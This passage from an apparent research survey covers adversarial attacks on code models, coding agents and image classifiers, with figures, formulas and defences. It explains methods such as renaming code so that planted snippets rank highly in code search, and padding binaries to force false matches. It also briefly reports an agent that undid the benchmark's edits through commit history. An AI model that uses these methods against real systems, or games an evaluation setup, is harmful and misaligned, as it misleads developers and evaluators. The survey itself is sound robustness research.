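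On VulnPatchPairs itself, the seven models tested got between 8% and 15% of pairs right. These percentages aren't comparable with the accuracies in Risse and Böhme's table, because a pair counts here only if the model classifies both functions correctly. Ordinary accuracy is 50% plus half the net score, which for Grok 4.3 was about 61% on the 1,000 pairs. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found the same weakness with recently discovered flaws. Some detectors caught many vulnerable functions, but few classified the functions correctly after the flaw was fixed.

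The models' internal values contain more information than their answers do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple linear classifier on these values to pick the flawed function in each pair. It was right on 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, compared with 50% to 57% for the verdicts of six models. But on pairs where the repair had removed code, its accuracy fell to 55%. It had probably learned to detect the added code that usually comes with a repair rather than the absence of the flaw.

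Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, took flaws that language-model detectors had caught in C and C++ code and measured how many the detectors still caught after edits designed to keep the code compilable.

Edits can also lower detection even when they aren't designed to hide a flaw. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) rewrote whole codebases with changes modelled on ordinary software development, without regard to where the flaw was. Language-model agents found the flaw 32.8% of the time in the original code and 20.4% in the rewritten code. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, but only to 49.7% under the artificial edits that earlier studies used. Tests built only from artificial edits may therefore overstate how well a detector handles everyday changes.

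### What a fair test reports

Researchers testing a vulnerability detector's robustness should first report how many edited programs compile and how many pass the project's tests. Compiling the programs would have been enough to catch the misplaced loop counter. Passing the tests is better evidence that behaviour is unchanged, though no procedure can prove this for every program.

Neither check shows that the flaw is still there. Test suites mostly cover normal use, while a flaw often appears only with unusual input. An edit to `get` could add a bounds check by accident, and every test with a valid `i` would still pass. The detector would then be right to change its answer, but the experiment would count this as an error. The best evidence is an input that triggers the flaw before and after the edit, but not after the repair. This would be possible for 1,541 of the 5,705 pairs in Cichoń and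 Dmitruk's collection, which come from flaws that researchers have reproduced by running the code.

The test should report separate results for kinds of edit that were absent from training, because a single average over familiar and unfamiliar edits would hide the difference that Risse and Böhme found. It should also include repaired functions and report all four outcomes, so that a detector that flags everything doesn't appear robust. Small differences need a margin of error. On a set of 200 pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk treat a gap of three percentage points between two models as noise.

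## Large code models and coding agents given rewritten programs

Most of the code models described so far were small and trained for a single task. Developers now also use much larger models, often inside coding agents that read a project's files, edit them and run its tests over many steps. Rewritten code can mislead these systems too, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers choose the rewrites.

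### Average case and worst case

A random rewrite comes from a procedure that ignores the model's answers. An attack such as DAMP or ALERT instead searches for a rewrite that does as much damage as possible to one model. Let p₀ be the probability that a model succeeds on the original program, and p(v) the probability that it succeeds on a variant v. Then

average-case drop = p₀ − mean of p(v)

worst-case drop = p₀ − lowest p(v)

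Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on the original program, and 85%, 75% and 50% of the time on three equally likely variants. Its mean success rate on the variants is 70%, so the average-case drop is 10 percentage points, while the worst-case drop is 30 points. Over the same set of variants, the worst-case drop is never smaller than the average-case drop, so random tests give a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

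### Random rewrites of whole projects

In *A Jagged Frontier* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues measured the average-case performance of coding agents on rewritten programs. Each task consisted of a software project, a description of a problem in it, and tests that a correct fix must pass. The researchers wrote 14 edits for Python code, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or renaming a local variable to a synonym. Two of the edits add unused strings or methods containing words from the task description, so an agent that searches for those words will find these decoys as well as the relevant code.

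A sampler builds each variant of a project as follows:

1. It picks three of the 14 edits at random.
2. For each edit, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference fix changes, and never touches the tests.
3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the edit is possible.
4. For a decoy edit, it draws up to five keywords from the task description and limits the number of files that each can reach.

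Variants may therefore differ from the original in anything from a few files to most of the project. Researchers can change the distribution of variants through these settings, and the measured drop is an average over the distribution they choose. This distribution is harsher than ordinary differences in coding style because every variant rewrites the code that the agent has to fix and may add decoys aimed at the task.

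Mahmud and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all of these tasks. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The first, mini-SWE-agent, is simple and uses a single agent. The second, OpenCode, has more tools and can call on sub-agents.

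An agent can fail a task it solved a minute earlier, so a single failure on a rewritten project proves little. The researchers therefore ran each agent 20 times on every original project and once on each of 20 variants. They could have run fewer variants several times each, but that would have been less precise. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

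(K · σ² + ν) / R,

where σ² measures how much the success probability differs between variants and ν is the average variance from the agent's own randomness. If σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.12, 20 runs on 20 variants give a variance of 0.008. Five runs on each of four variants give 0.016, twice as much.

The averages over the four models were:

| Scaffold | Tasks | Solved, original code | Drop on rewritten code, in points |
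|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The agents did worse on rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and task collection, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on the Pro tasks. These drops are small compared with those of code2vec or CodeBERT under attack. One reason may be that an agent can run the code, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on how the code looks.

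The models' ranking by robustness changed with the scaffold. On the Verified tasks, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent but 0.5 in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and tasks rather than on the model alone.

Chance could account for some of this reshuffling. With 28 tasks and 20 runs of each, the margin of error for a single drop is, by a rough calculation, up to four points, which is more than the gap between many of the models. Qwen's change of 5.3 points is the strongest evidence of a real difference, but because it is the most striking of several comparisons, it may also be partly due to chance. Still, a small drop in one scaffold does not guarantee a small drop in another.

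The paper's claim that the damage is concentrated in a few tasks has weaker support. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold changed significantly, and chance alone could produce up to about 22. Three tasks account for two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. The largest loss among them, 50 points, was on Element Web, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript, although the edits apply only to Python files.

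The researchers checked the edits by applying each one separately to three projects and running more than 42,000 tests, all of which gave the same outcome as before. They didn't rerun the tests on every rewritten project before an agent started work, so any faulty edit they missed would count as a failure by the agent. Hort and colleagues found that published edits often fail on new code.

Rewriting the code also raised the cost of successful runs on the Verified tasks in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. Part of the increase comes from reading longer files, since many edits add code. In one unsuccessful run, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword and was misled by the decoys in the results. In another, Kimi attributed a failing test to a string that an edit had split in two, and submitted a wrong fix. MiniMax found the edits in a project's commit history and undid them before making its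 fix.

### Translating edited programs

The agent study did not include older models for comparison. In December 2025, *SoK* compared newer models with older ones on code translation, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. It tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3 on 200 examples from each of two benchmarks. For the older transformers, CodeT5, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART and UniXcoder, it used the scores in the benchmarks' original papers.

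The first benchmark, CoTR, covers translation between Java and Python. Its edits preserve behaviour, for example by exchanging one kind of loop for another. Pass@1 is the share of original programs that a model translates correctly on its first attempt, and RP@1 is the corresponding share for edited programs. The robustness drop is

RD@1 = 1 − RP@1 / Pass@1.

If a model translates 0.60 of the original programs correctly and 0.45 of the edited ones, the drop is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25. The model has lost a quarter of its successes, although its score has fallen by only 15 percentage points. Averaged over five ways of wording the prompt, the results were:

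| Model | Java to Python, original | Java to Python, edited | Drop | Python to Java, original | Python to Java, edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.058 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.078 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.069 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.078 | 0.746 | 0.697 | 0.066 |
| o3 | 0.889 | 0.784 | 0.118 | 0.821 | 0.740 | 0.099 |
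| Qwen3-235B | 0.880 | 0.765 | 0.131 | 0.558 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.852 | 0.739 | 0.133 | 0.795 | 0.716 | 0.100 |

*SoK* reports that the large models lost less performance than the earlier transformers under every type of edit in this benchmark. Qwen3 did poorly in Java largely because the tests rejected output that didn't follow the required format. (Its drop of 0.383 is the average of the drops for the five prompts, so it differs from the 0.312 calculated from its two average scores.) The three models with explicit reasoning, o3, Qwen3 and Gemini, lost more than the other three.

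The second benchmark, CodeRobustness, tests translation between Java and C#. It uses BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short word sequences. When programs were rearranged in the order of a breadth-first walk through their syntax trees, the earlier transformers lost 83% of their score and the large models lost 46% to 72%. But the earlier models had trained on this dataset and started from an average of 79.0, compared with 16.8 to 28.9 for the large models. After the edit, the earlier models scored 13.3, about the same as the best large model. Relative drops can therefore make a model with a low starting score look robust.

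Another edit in CodeRobustness deletes part of the program's syntax tree, which can change what the program does. A faithful translation of the shortened program should differ from the reference translation, so a lower score isn't necessarily an error. CoTR gives better evidence than CodeRobustness that large models resist these edits more than earlier models did. The edits in both benchmarks came from existing datasets, and nobody searched for edits that would mislead GPT-4o or o3 in particular.

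### Moving the wrong code up the search results

In *Vulnerable Code Search* (August 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues did search for damaging edits. A code search engine typically uses an embedding model to turn each piece of code into a vector in advance. It then turns a developer's query into a vector and ranks the code by similarity to the query. The attack renames variables and functions in an irrelevant piece of code until it ranks highly for a chosen query. An attacker could plant such code in a public repository that the search engine indexes.

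The attacker needs white-box access to one embedding model, which serves as a substitute for the target. For each token t in a name, the attack estimates how much the similarity to the query would rise if another token t′ took its place:

influence = (e(t′) − e(t)) · Σᵢ gᵢ

Here e is a token's vector and gᵢ is the gradient of the similarity at the i-th place where t occurs in that name. The attack adds a bonus for tokens close to a word in the query and preserves naming conventions such as underscores. It makes five passes and keeps the version with the highest similarity.

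In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the code is a function called `write_fits`, which saves a table to a file. The attack renames the function `load_fast` and changes the other names to match, but the function still only saves data. Its similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the substitute model, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger.

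Wang and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank for the correct result. A correct result in first place contributes 1, and one in second place 0.5. In the first test, each query had its own collection of code, and the attack aimed a tenth of the irrelevant pieces at that query. In the second, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 pieces, with one edited piece aimed at each query. The edits always came from CodeT5+, and the results, multiplied by 100, were:

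| Search model | Separate collections, before | After | Shared collection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 40.8 |
| OASIS | 80.6 | 6.0 | 78.9 | 67.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 | 6.0 | 81.2 | 66.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 (closed) | 87.1 | 9.5 | – | – |

A search engine would get an MRR of 6 if every correct result ranked about 17th. Pushing the score that low requires many edited pieces per query. With only one edited piece per query, that piece often ranked first, but the correct result almost always stayed in the top five. The test with one piece per query is closer to what an attacker with limited access to a collection could achieve.

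The edits also transferred to two closed language models that choose a function to match a description. When Wang and colleagues replaced two wrong candidates with edited versions, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 15 to 20. On Python, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 96% to 81%. Almost two-thirds of the average loss remained when they left out the gradient and relied on similarity to the query's words. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from filling code with words from the query, which requires little knowledge of the target.

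Retraining CodeT5+ on edited code gave limited protection. Training only for robustness made the attack much weaker, but the share of queries with the correct result in the top five fell from 88.0% to 42.6%. Mixing in ordinary training preserved search quality and blocked edits made before retraining, but a new attack on the retrained model still raised similarity by 34.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 39.9 for the original model.

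### Missed and false matches in compiled programs

Compiled programs often contain no variable or function names, so an attacker has to change the machine instructions. Security analysts use binary code similarity detectors to find known code, such as a vulnerable function, in programs whose source they don't have. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, February 2026) tested six of these detectors: Genius, Gemini (unrelated to Google's models), Asm2Vec, SAFE, Trex and BinShot. All six are specialised and much smaller than the models above. The study applied eight kinds of edit to 620 programs, producing 9,565 variants.

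Most of the tests looked for missed matches, where a detector fails to recognise two versions of the same function. No search guided these edits, so they measure something close to the average case. One group of edits replaces instructions with equivalents, reorders them and swaps registers, the processor's small storage slots. Another changes the order of a function's basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps between them. Recall, the share of true matches that a detector finds, changed as follows:

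| Detector | Instructions and registers, before | After | Block order, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.943 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.907 |
| Gemini | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.905 | 0.857 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.819 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| SAFE | 0.782 | 0.509 | 0.762 | 0.695 |
| Trex | 0.905 | 0.831 | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| BinShot | 0.953 | 0.271 | 0.972 | 0.036 |

BinShot processes instructions in the order they appear and has no information about the jumps between blocks, so it misses nearly every match when the blocks are reordered. Genius and Gemini use a graph of those jumps, so reordering barely affects them. Control-flow flattening is harder for them because it routes all the blocks through a single switch, which changes the graph. With flattening, Genius's recall fell from 0.952 to 0.279, while BinShot was relatively robust.

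Causing a false match, where a detector takes two different functions for the same one, required a search. The attack adds instructions at the start of a function, behind a jump that skips them. At each step, it draws 20 candidate instructions from the target function and keeps the one that raises BinShot's similarity score most, repeating until BinShot reports a match. The researchers tried to make 10,366 functions match each of ten unrelated targets. With at most 20 added instructions, the success rate was between 61% and 98%, depending on the target. With at most 100, it was about 99% or higher for all ten.

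In Uhm and colleagues' results, these false matches transfer to similar models much less strongly than the paper describes. On average across the ten targets, Trex accepted about 14% of the pairs built against BinShot, Asm2Vec about 10%, and the other three models less than 4%. The paper gives no error rates for the same pairs before the attack, so the added instructions may not have caused all of these errors.

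### Letting a language model invent the edits

A worst-case search can only find rewrites that its edits are able to produce. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, counted just eight distinct kinds of edit in the earlier studies they reviewed. Their system has a language model invent new ones, in three steps:

1. The model reads five programs and proposes an edit that would work on all of them and differs from every edit proposed so far.
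2. The model writes several programs that carry out the edit. The system runs each one on 1,000 test programs and keeps the best.
3. A beam search combines the edits. It applies every edit to the most promising versions of a program, discards results that no longer work, and keeps those that a clone detector rates furthest from the original.

A clone detector judges whether two programs do the same thing, with a distance of 0 for a certain match and 1 for a certain mismatch. In step 2, the score of a candidate T is

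R(T) = average of A(x, T(x)) · L(x, T(x)),

where A is 1 if the edited program passes its unit tests and 0 otherwise, and L is the distance. A candidate that works on 60% of programs and moves those by 0.5 scores 0.30. One that works on 90% and moves them by 0.4 scores 0.36, so the system prefers it.

The paper lists 20 new edits. One, which stores a program's variables in a different form, worked on 840 of the 1,000 programs, while another worked on only 11. Against a fine-tuned CodeBERT, the combined edits produced an average distance of 0.947, compared with 0.243 for edits from earlier work. The detector therefore looked fairly robust under the old edits but failed almost completely under the new ones. The distance was also above 0.8 for EmbeddingGemma, a newer embedding model.

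Edits such as "Temporal State Inversion with Deferred Execution Queue" produce code that few people would write, so they are a better test of how well a detector handles deliberate disguise than ordinary refactoring.

Hooda and colleagues could search in this way because a clone detector returns a distance after a single query. Estimating an agent's success rate takes many runs. Mahmud and colleagues needed 2,160 runs to measure the average drop for one model in one scaffold, and a search would need a new estimate for each promising variant. None of these studies ran such a search against a coding agent, so the worst-case drop could be far larger than 6.7 points.

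## How these attacks differ from attacks on images

Research on images set the pattern for attacks on text and code, but only part of the method carries over. The main differences are:

| | Images | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel, independently | Letters, words or sentences, each replaced whole | Names, statements and layout, within the language's rules |
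| What stands in for "small" | A norm, such as the largest change to any pixel | A similarity score, a limit on changed words, or readers' ratings | Unchanged behaviour, sometimes with natural-looking names |
| Role of the gradient | Sets the change directly | Ranks possible replacements, or plays no part | Picks new names, or plays no part |
| Check on validity | Arithmetic | Readers or a second model | Compiling the program and running tests |
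| Transfer to other models | Common, but weaker than a direct attack | Weak for TextFooler on long reviews, strong for some rewrites by language models | About half of the forged programming styles |
| What a certificate covers | Every change within a radius | Listed synonyms, or limited moves, insertions and deletions | No certificate in the code studies above |

The row on transfer has the least consistent evidence. The figures for text and code come from different models and kinds of edit, so they don't show which domain's examples transfer better.

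### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is the standard attack for testing image classifiers. It takes a small step that raises the loss, then returns to the nearest permitted image if the step went too far. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the size of the step and Π is the projection, the return to the permitted set.

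Under the max norm, the projection is simple because each pixel has its own limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the limit ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the step size α is 2/255 (about 0.008). If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, it reaches 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, so the projection sets it back to 0.531. As long as the values stay between 0 and 1, the result is always a displayable image, apart from rounding.

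In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at different points but reached similar losses. The researchers conjecture that other attacks using only gradients won't find much higher losses. The experiments can't rule out a rare point with a higher loss, but they give some reason to treat the attack's result as close to the worst case.

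Text has no equivalent of the projection used in attacks on images, because there is no formula for finding the nearest grammatical sentence with the same meaning. Replacing each altered word vector with that of the nearest real word may undo much of the gradient step. It also treats each position separately, although grammar and meaning depend on how the words fit together. FreeLB avoids the problem by leaving the altered vectors as they are. This is enough for training, but an attacker can't use it to produce text because the altered vectors don't correspond to real words.

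Among the attacks on code, DAMP comes closest to using a projection, because it only has to choose from a list of legal names. No such list covers every way to restructure a program, so Quiring and colleagues searched through complete programs.

### From a feature vector back to a real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They write φ for the function that turns a real object z, such as a program, into a feature vector x = φ(z). Gradients can pass back through φ for images and word-based text models, but not for the code attribution systems that Quiring and colleagues attacked. The attacker therefore applies a sequence of edits T to the object itself and sees how the features change. Code2vec is closer to the text case because it has a learned vector for each name.

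Pierazzi and colleagues require an attack to state four constraints. The table applies them to the film review and the sorting function from the first section:

| Constraint | "Perfect" becomes "Spotless" | `array` becomes `ttypes` |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the edits the attacker can make | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Rename a variable everywhere it occurs |
| Preserved semantics: what must stay the same | The meaning, as readers judge it | The output for every input, in practice for a set of tests |
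| Plausibility: the result looks genuine to a person | Probably met, though "spotless performance" is slightly unusual | Doubtful, since `ttypes` has no obvious link to sorting |
| Robustness to preprocessing: automatic clean-up leaves the edit in place | A spell checker leaves it alone, but synonym encoding could cancel it | A tool that gives all variables standard names removes it |

The last constraint is missing from the four kinds that Morris and colleagues listed for text.

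Meeting these constraints can force further changes on the attacker. If "a perfect film" becomes "an immaculate film", the article has to change too. If the gradient favours a new name at only one place in a program, the attacker still has to rename every other occurrence. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes in the vector side-effect features, η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted. Because no gradient chose η, it can help or hurt the attack. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.3, δ lowers that lead by 0.5, and the effects simply add up. If η raises the lead by 0.1, the attack still succeeds with a final lead of −0.1. If η raises it by 0.3, the correct label stays ahead by 0.1 and the attack fails.

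The attacker usually can't calculate side effects exactly. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated them in an attack on a detector of malicious Android apps. They copied working pieces of code from harmless apps, tried each in a minimal app to see which features it added, and used those estimates to choose which pieces to add to the malicious apps. They kept the added code from running by placing it behind a condition that is always false but hard for an analysis tool to identify as false. With full knowledge of the detector, they found an evasive version of every malicious app in their experiments, excluding those on which the copying tool failed.

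They also prove two conditions for finding a real object that matches a feature-space attack. The first, a necessary condition, is that some permitted change δ to the features must fool the classifier. If none does, no edit to the object can succeed. This is why a proof that the classifier is robust across a box of word vectors also covers every sentence whose words lie in the box. But a point in the box that fools the classifier may not match any sentence, so finding one doesn't prove that a real attack exists.

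The second condition is that, for every permitted δ, the attacker has a valid sequence of edits that produces exactly x + δ. Together with the first condition, this is sufficient. Images meet the second condition, apart from rounding, because the attacker can set each pixel separately. The film review meets it if the permitted changes are swaps from fixed synonym lists and every combination counts as valid. If the whole text must also be grammatical, some combinations are no longer valid. Renaming meets it for the vectors of legal names, but not for the points between them. An attack can still succeed without meeting this condition, but the attacker has to search for it.

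### Is the definition for images cleaner?

The norm used to limit changes to images is more precise than the notion of meaning used for text, but it is only a proxy for whether the correct label stays the same. A change that is small under the norm can still alter the correct label, and a large one can leave it unchanged.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a change to an image can be subtle to a viewer but large by the usual norms, as when the whole image moves sideways by one pixel.

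Keeping pixel changes small does not guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits so that people read them differently. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but models trained to ignore such changes still classified it as a 3. Another model was certified to keep the same label for 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On altered digits within that limit, its labels matched people's for 60% of those made automatically and 12% of those made by hand. The certificates were valid, but they also covered alterations that should have changed the label.

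A limit of 0.4 is about 25 times the one usually applied to large photographs, so these failure rates don't apply directly to attacks at the usual limit. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found a milder form of the problem at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From a small human study, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

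Choosing a better distance can't fully solve this. Under an ideal distance, every input would be closer to all inputs that share its correct label than to any input that doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label any input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. The argument doesn't depend on pixels, so it also applies to similarity scores for sentences.

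Equivalence between two programs has an exact definition, but it is undecidable, so Pierazzi and colleagues define it in practice by a set of tests. For images, a norm is easy to check but only approximates whether two images look the same to a person. Text has neither an exact definition of equivalence nor an easy check for it.

Gilmer and colleagues' larger objection is that realistic attackers aren't limited to changes with a small norm. In 2018 they looked for a real system that someone would need to attack with undetectable changes and found no compelling case. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade detection, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

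"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" groups attackers by what they may submit: (1) an undetectable change, (2) any change that keeps the content, (3) any input that doesn't look suspicious, (4) any input that carries a required message or working program, or (5) anything at all. Malware belongs to the fourth group, since it only has to keep working. Requiring edited code to preserve a program's function is therefore closer to a real attacker's needs than limiting the size of the change with a norm, as attacks on images often do. Word substitution fits the second group if the attacker has to preserve a particular text, and the third otherwise.

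### Does training on unrealistic edits help?

Realistic adversarial examples take longer to produce than unrealistic ones, so a defender might prefer to train on unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on text, network traffic and Windows malware. The realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack in the same domain.

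For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters, and the realistic ones were TextFooler and PWWS. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, projected gradient descent changed the traffic features without regard to whether the result was possible. The realistic attack, FENCE, kept related features consistent, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edited program files and ran them to check that they still worked. Accuracy under the realistic attack was:

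| Task and realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| One botnet dataset, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave full protection to models that classify network traffic, some to text classifiers and almost none to malware detectors. Adding more unrealistic examples helped little. Using four times as many left accuracy on malware unchanged, and text classifiers trained on them for longer were still less robust than those trained on realistic examples from TextFooler.

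Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the vectors of the altered inputs. In the traffic data, both attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, and both relied most on one feature, the bytes sent from a particular port. In the malware data, the similarity was 0.39, and the realistic attack moved its examples much further. But three domains are too few to establish a rule, and the text results only partly fit. DeepWordBug's examples moved in almost the same direction as TextFooler's and about as far, yet gave much less protection. The researchers attribute this to DeepWordBug's examples covering a smaller part of the vector space.

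Two features of the experiments also affect the comparison. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the gradient-based examples came from a separate neural network. They may have been less useful because they transferred poorly to the random forest, though examples from two genetic searches didn't help either. The study also treats TextFooler as realistic, but readers in a study by Hauser and colleagues accepted only 24% of its replacements. The text results therefore show how well training on misspellings protects against word swaps, but not how well it protects against edits that readers would accept. None of the three tasks involved source code.

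### How robust image classifiers are now

Most image defences now face the same test. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including modified versions of projected gradient descent, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench records the results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 leaderboard models with ordinary classifiers. For the max norm, the averages were:

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Models | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
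|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.3% accuracy under attack and 93.6% without one. In 2017, the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 46% against their strongest attack. Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet compared with ordinary models of the same design.

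Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report higher ImageNet figures for recent designs. Swin-L, a large transformer, was 79.7% accurate without an attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. For their four models, accuracy was between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent alone.

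Larger models may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models of different sizes and extrapolated that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate the same limit for people, because attacks change some images so much that they no longer fit their labels. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the limit on how much an attack may change an image needs revision.

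A model can also resist small changes without classifying as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. The design leads to an average near 50%, because exactly one of the two models could agree with each choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%.

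*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for proving robustness when changes to an image are limited by straight-line distance. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change. If no score can change by more than L per unit of distance, and the top class leads the next by m, the prediction is certified not to change within a radius of m / (2L). S-GBT similarly limits the slopes of a text model's outputs.

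Certified radii are often small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier smoothing methods, with the radius measured as the sum of all changes to an image. The best of them certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 29.2% at 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 1 allows an average change of only about 0.0003 per value. AutoAttack may change every value by 0.031, which adds up to about 96. The certificates and the leaderboard scores therefore cover very different sets of changes. The paper reports that its own method certifies more images than standard smoothing and is almost ten times faster.

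*LipNeXt* (2026) applies Lipschitz certificates to billion-parameter image models. These certificates hold with certainty, whereas smoothing runs the model thousands to tens of thousands of times per image and leaves a chance of error, typically below 0.1%. By comparison, the largest model certified in the text studies was a 12-layer BERT.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Image researchers learned to distrust defences that had been tested only against existing attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For example, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) tested its model with an attack designed to exploit the model's structure.

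Some work on text and code also uses adaptive testing. Wang and colleagues attacked their code search model again after retraining it. But Yefet and colleagues tested their name filter only against an attacker unaware of it, and Yang and colleagues tested their retrained models only on old adversarial examples. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning as adaptive testing when they advise comparing smoothed models by averaged scores, since counting votes mainly hides the signal that an attack needs.

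Gilmer and colleagues also describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker. A stronger attacker can always do what a weaker one does, so such a result means that the stronger attack was poor. In the query-limited tests of LBA, for example, TextFooler succeeded far less often than attacks that used only the label, even though it had access to BERT's scores, so its low success rate there is weak evidence of BERT's robustness.

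Shared tools such as TextAttack make it easier to repeat an attack on text, but the studies of text and code still each use their own attacks and limits. The choice of attack matters more than it does for these image models. On one BERT news classifier, accuracy differed by up to eight percentage points between attacks run under the same limits.
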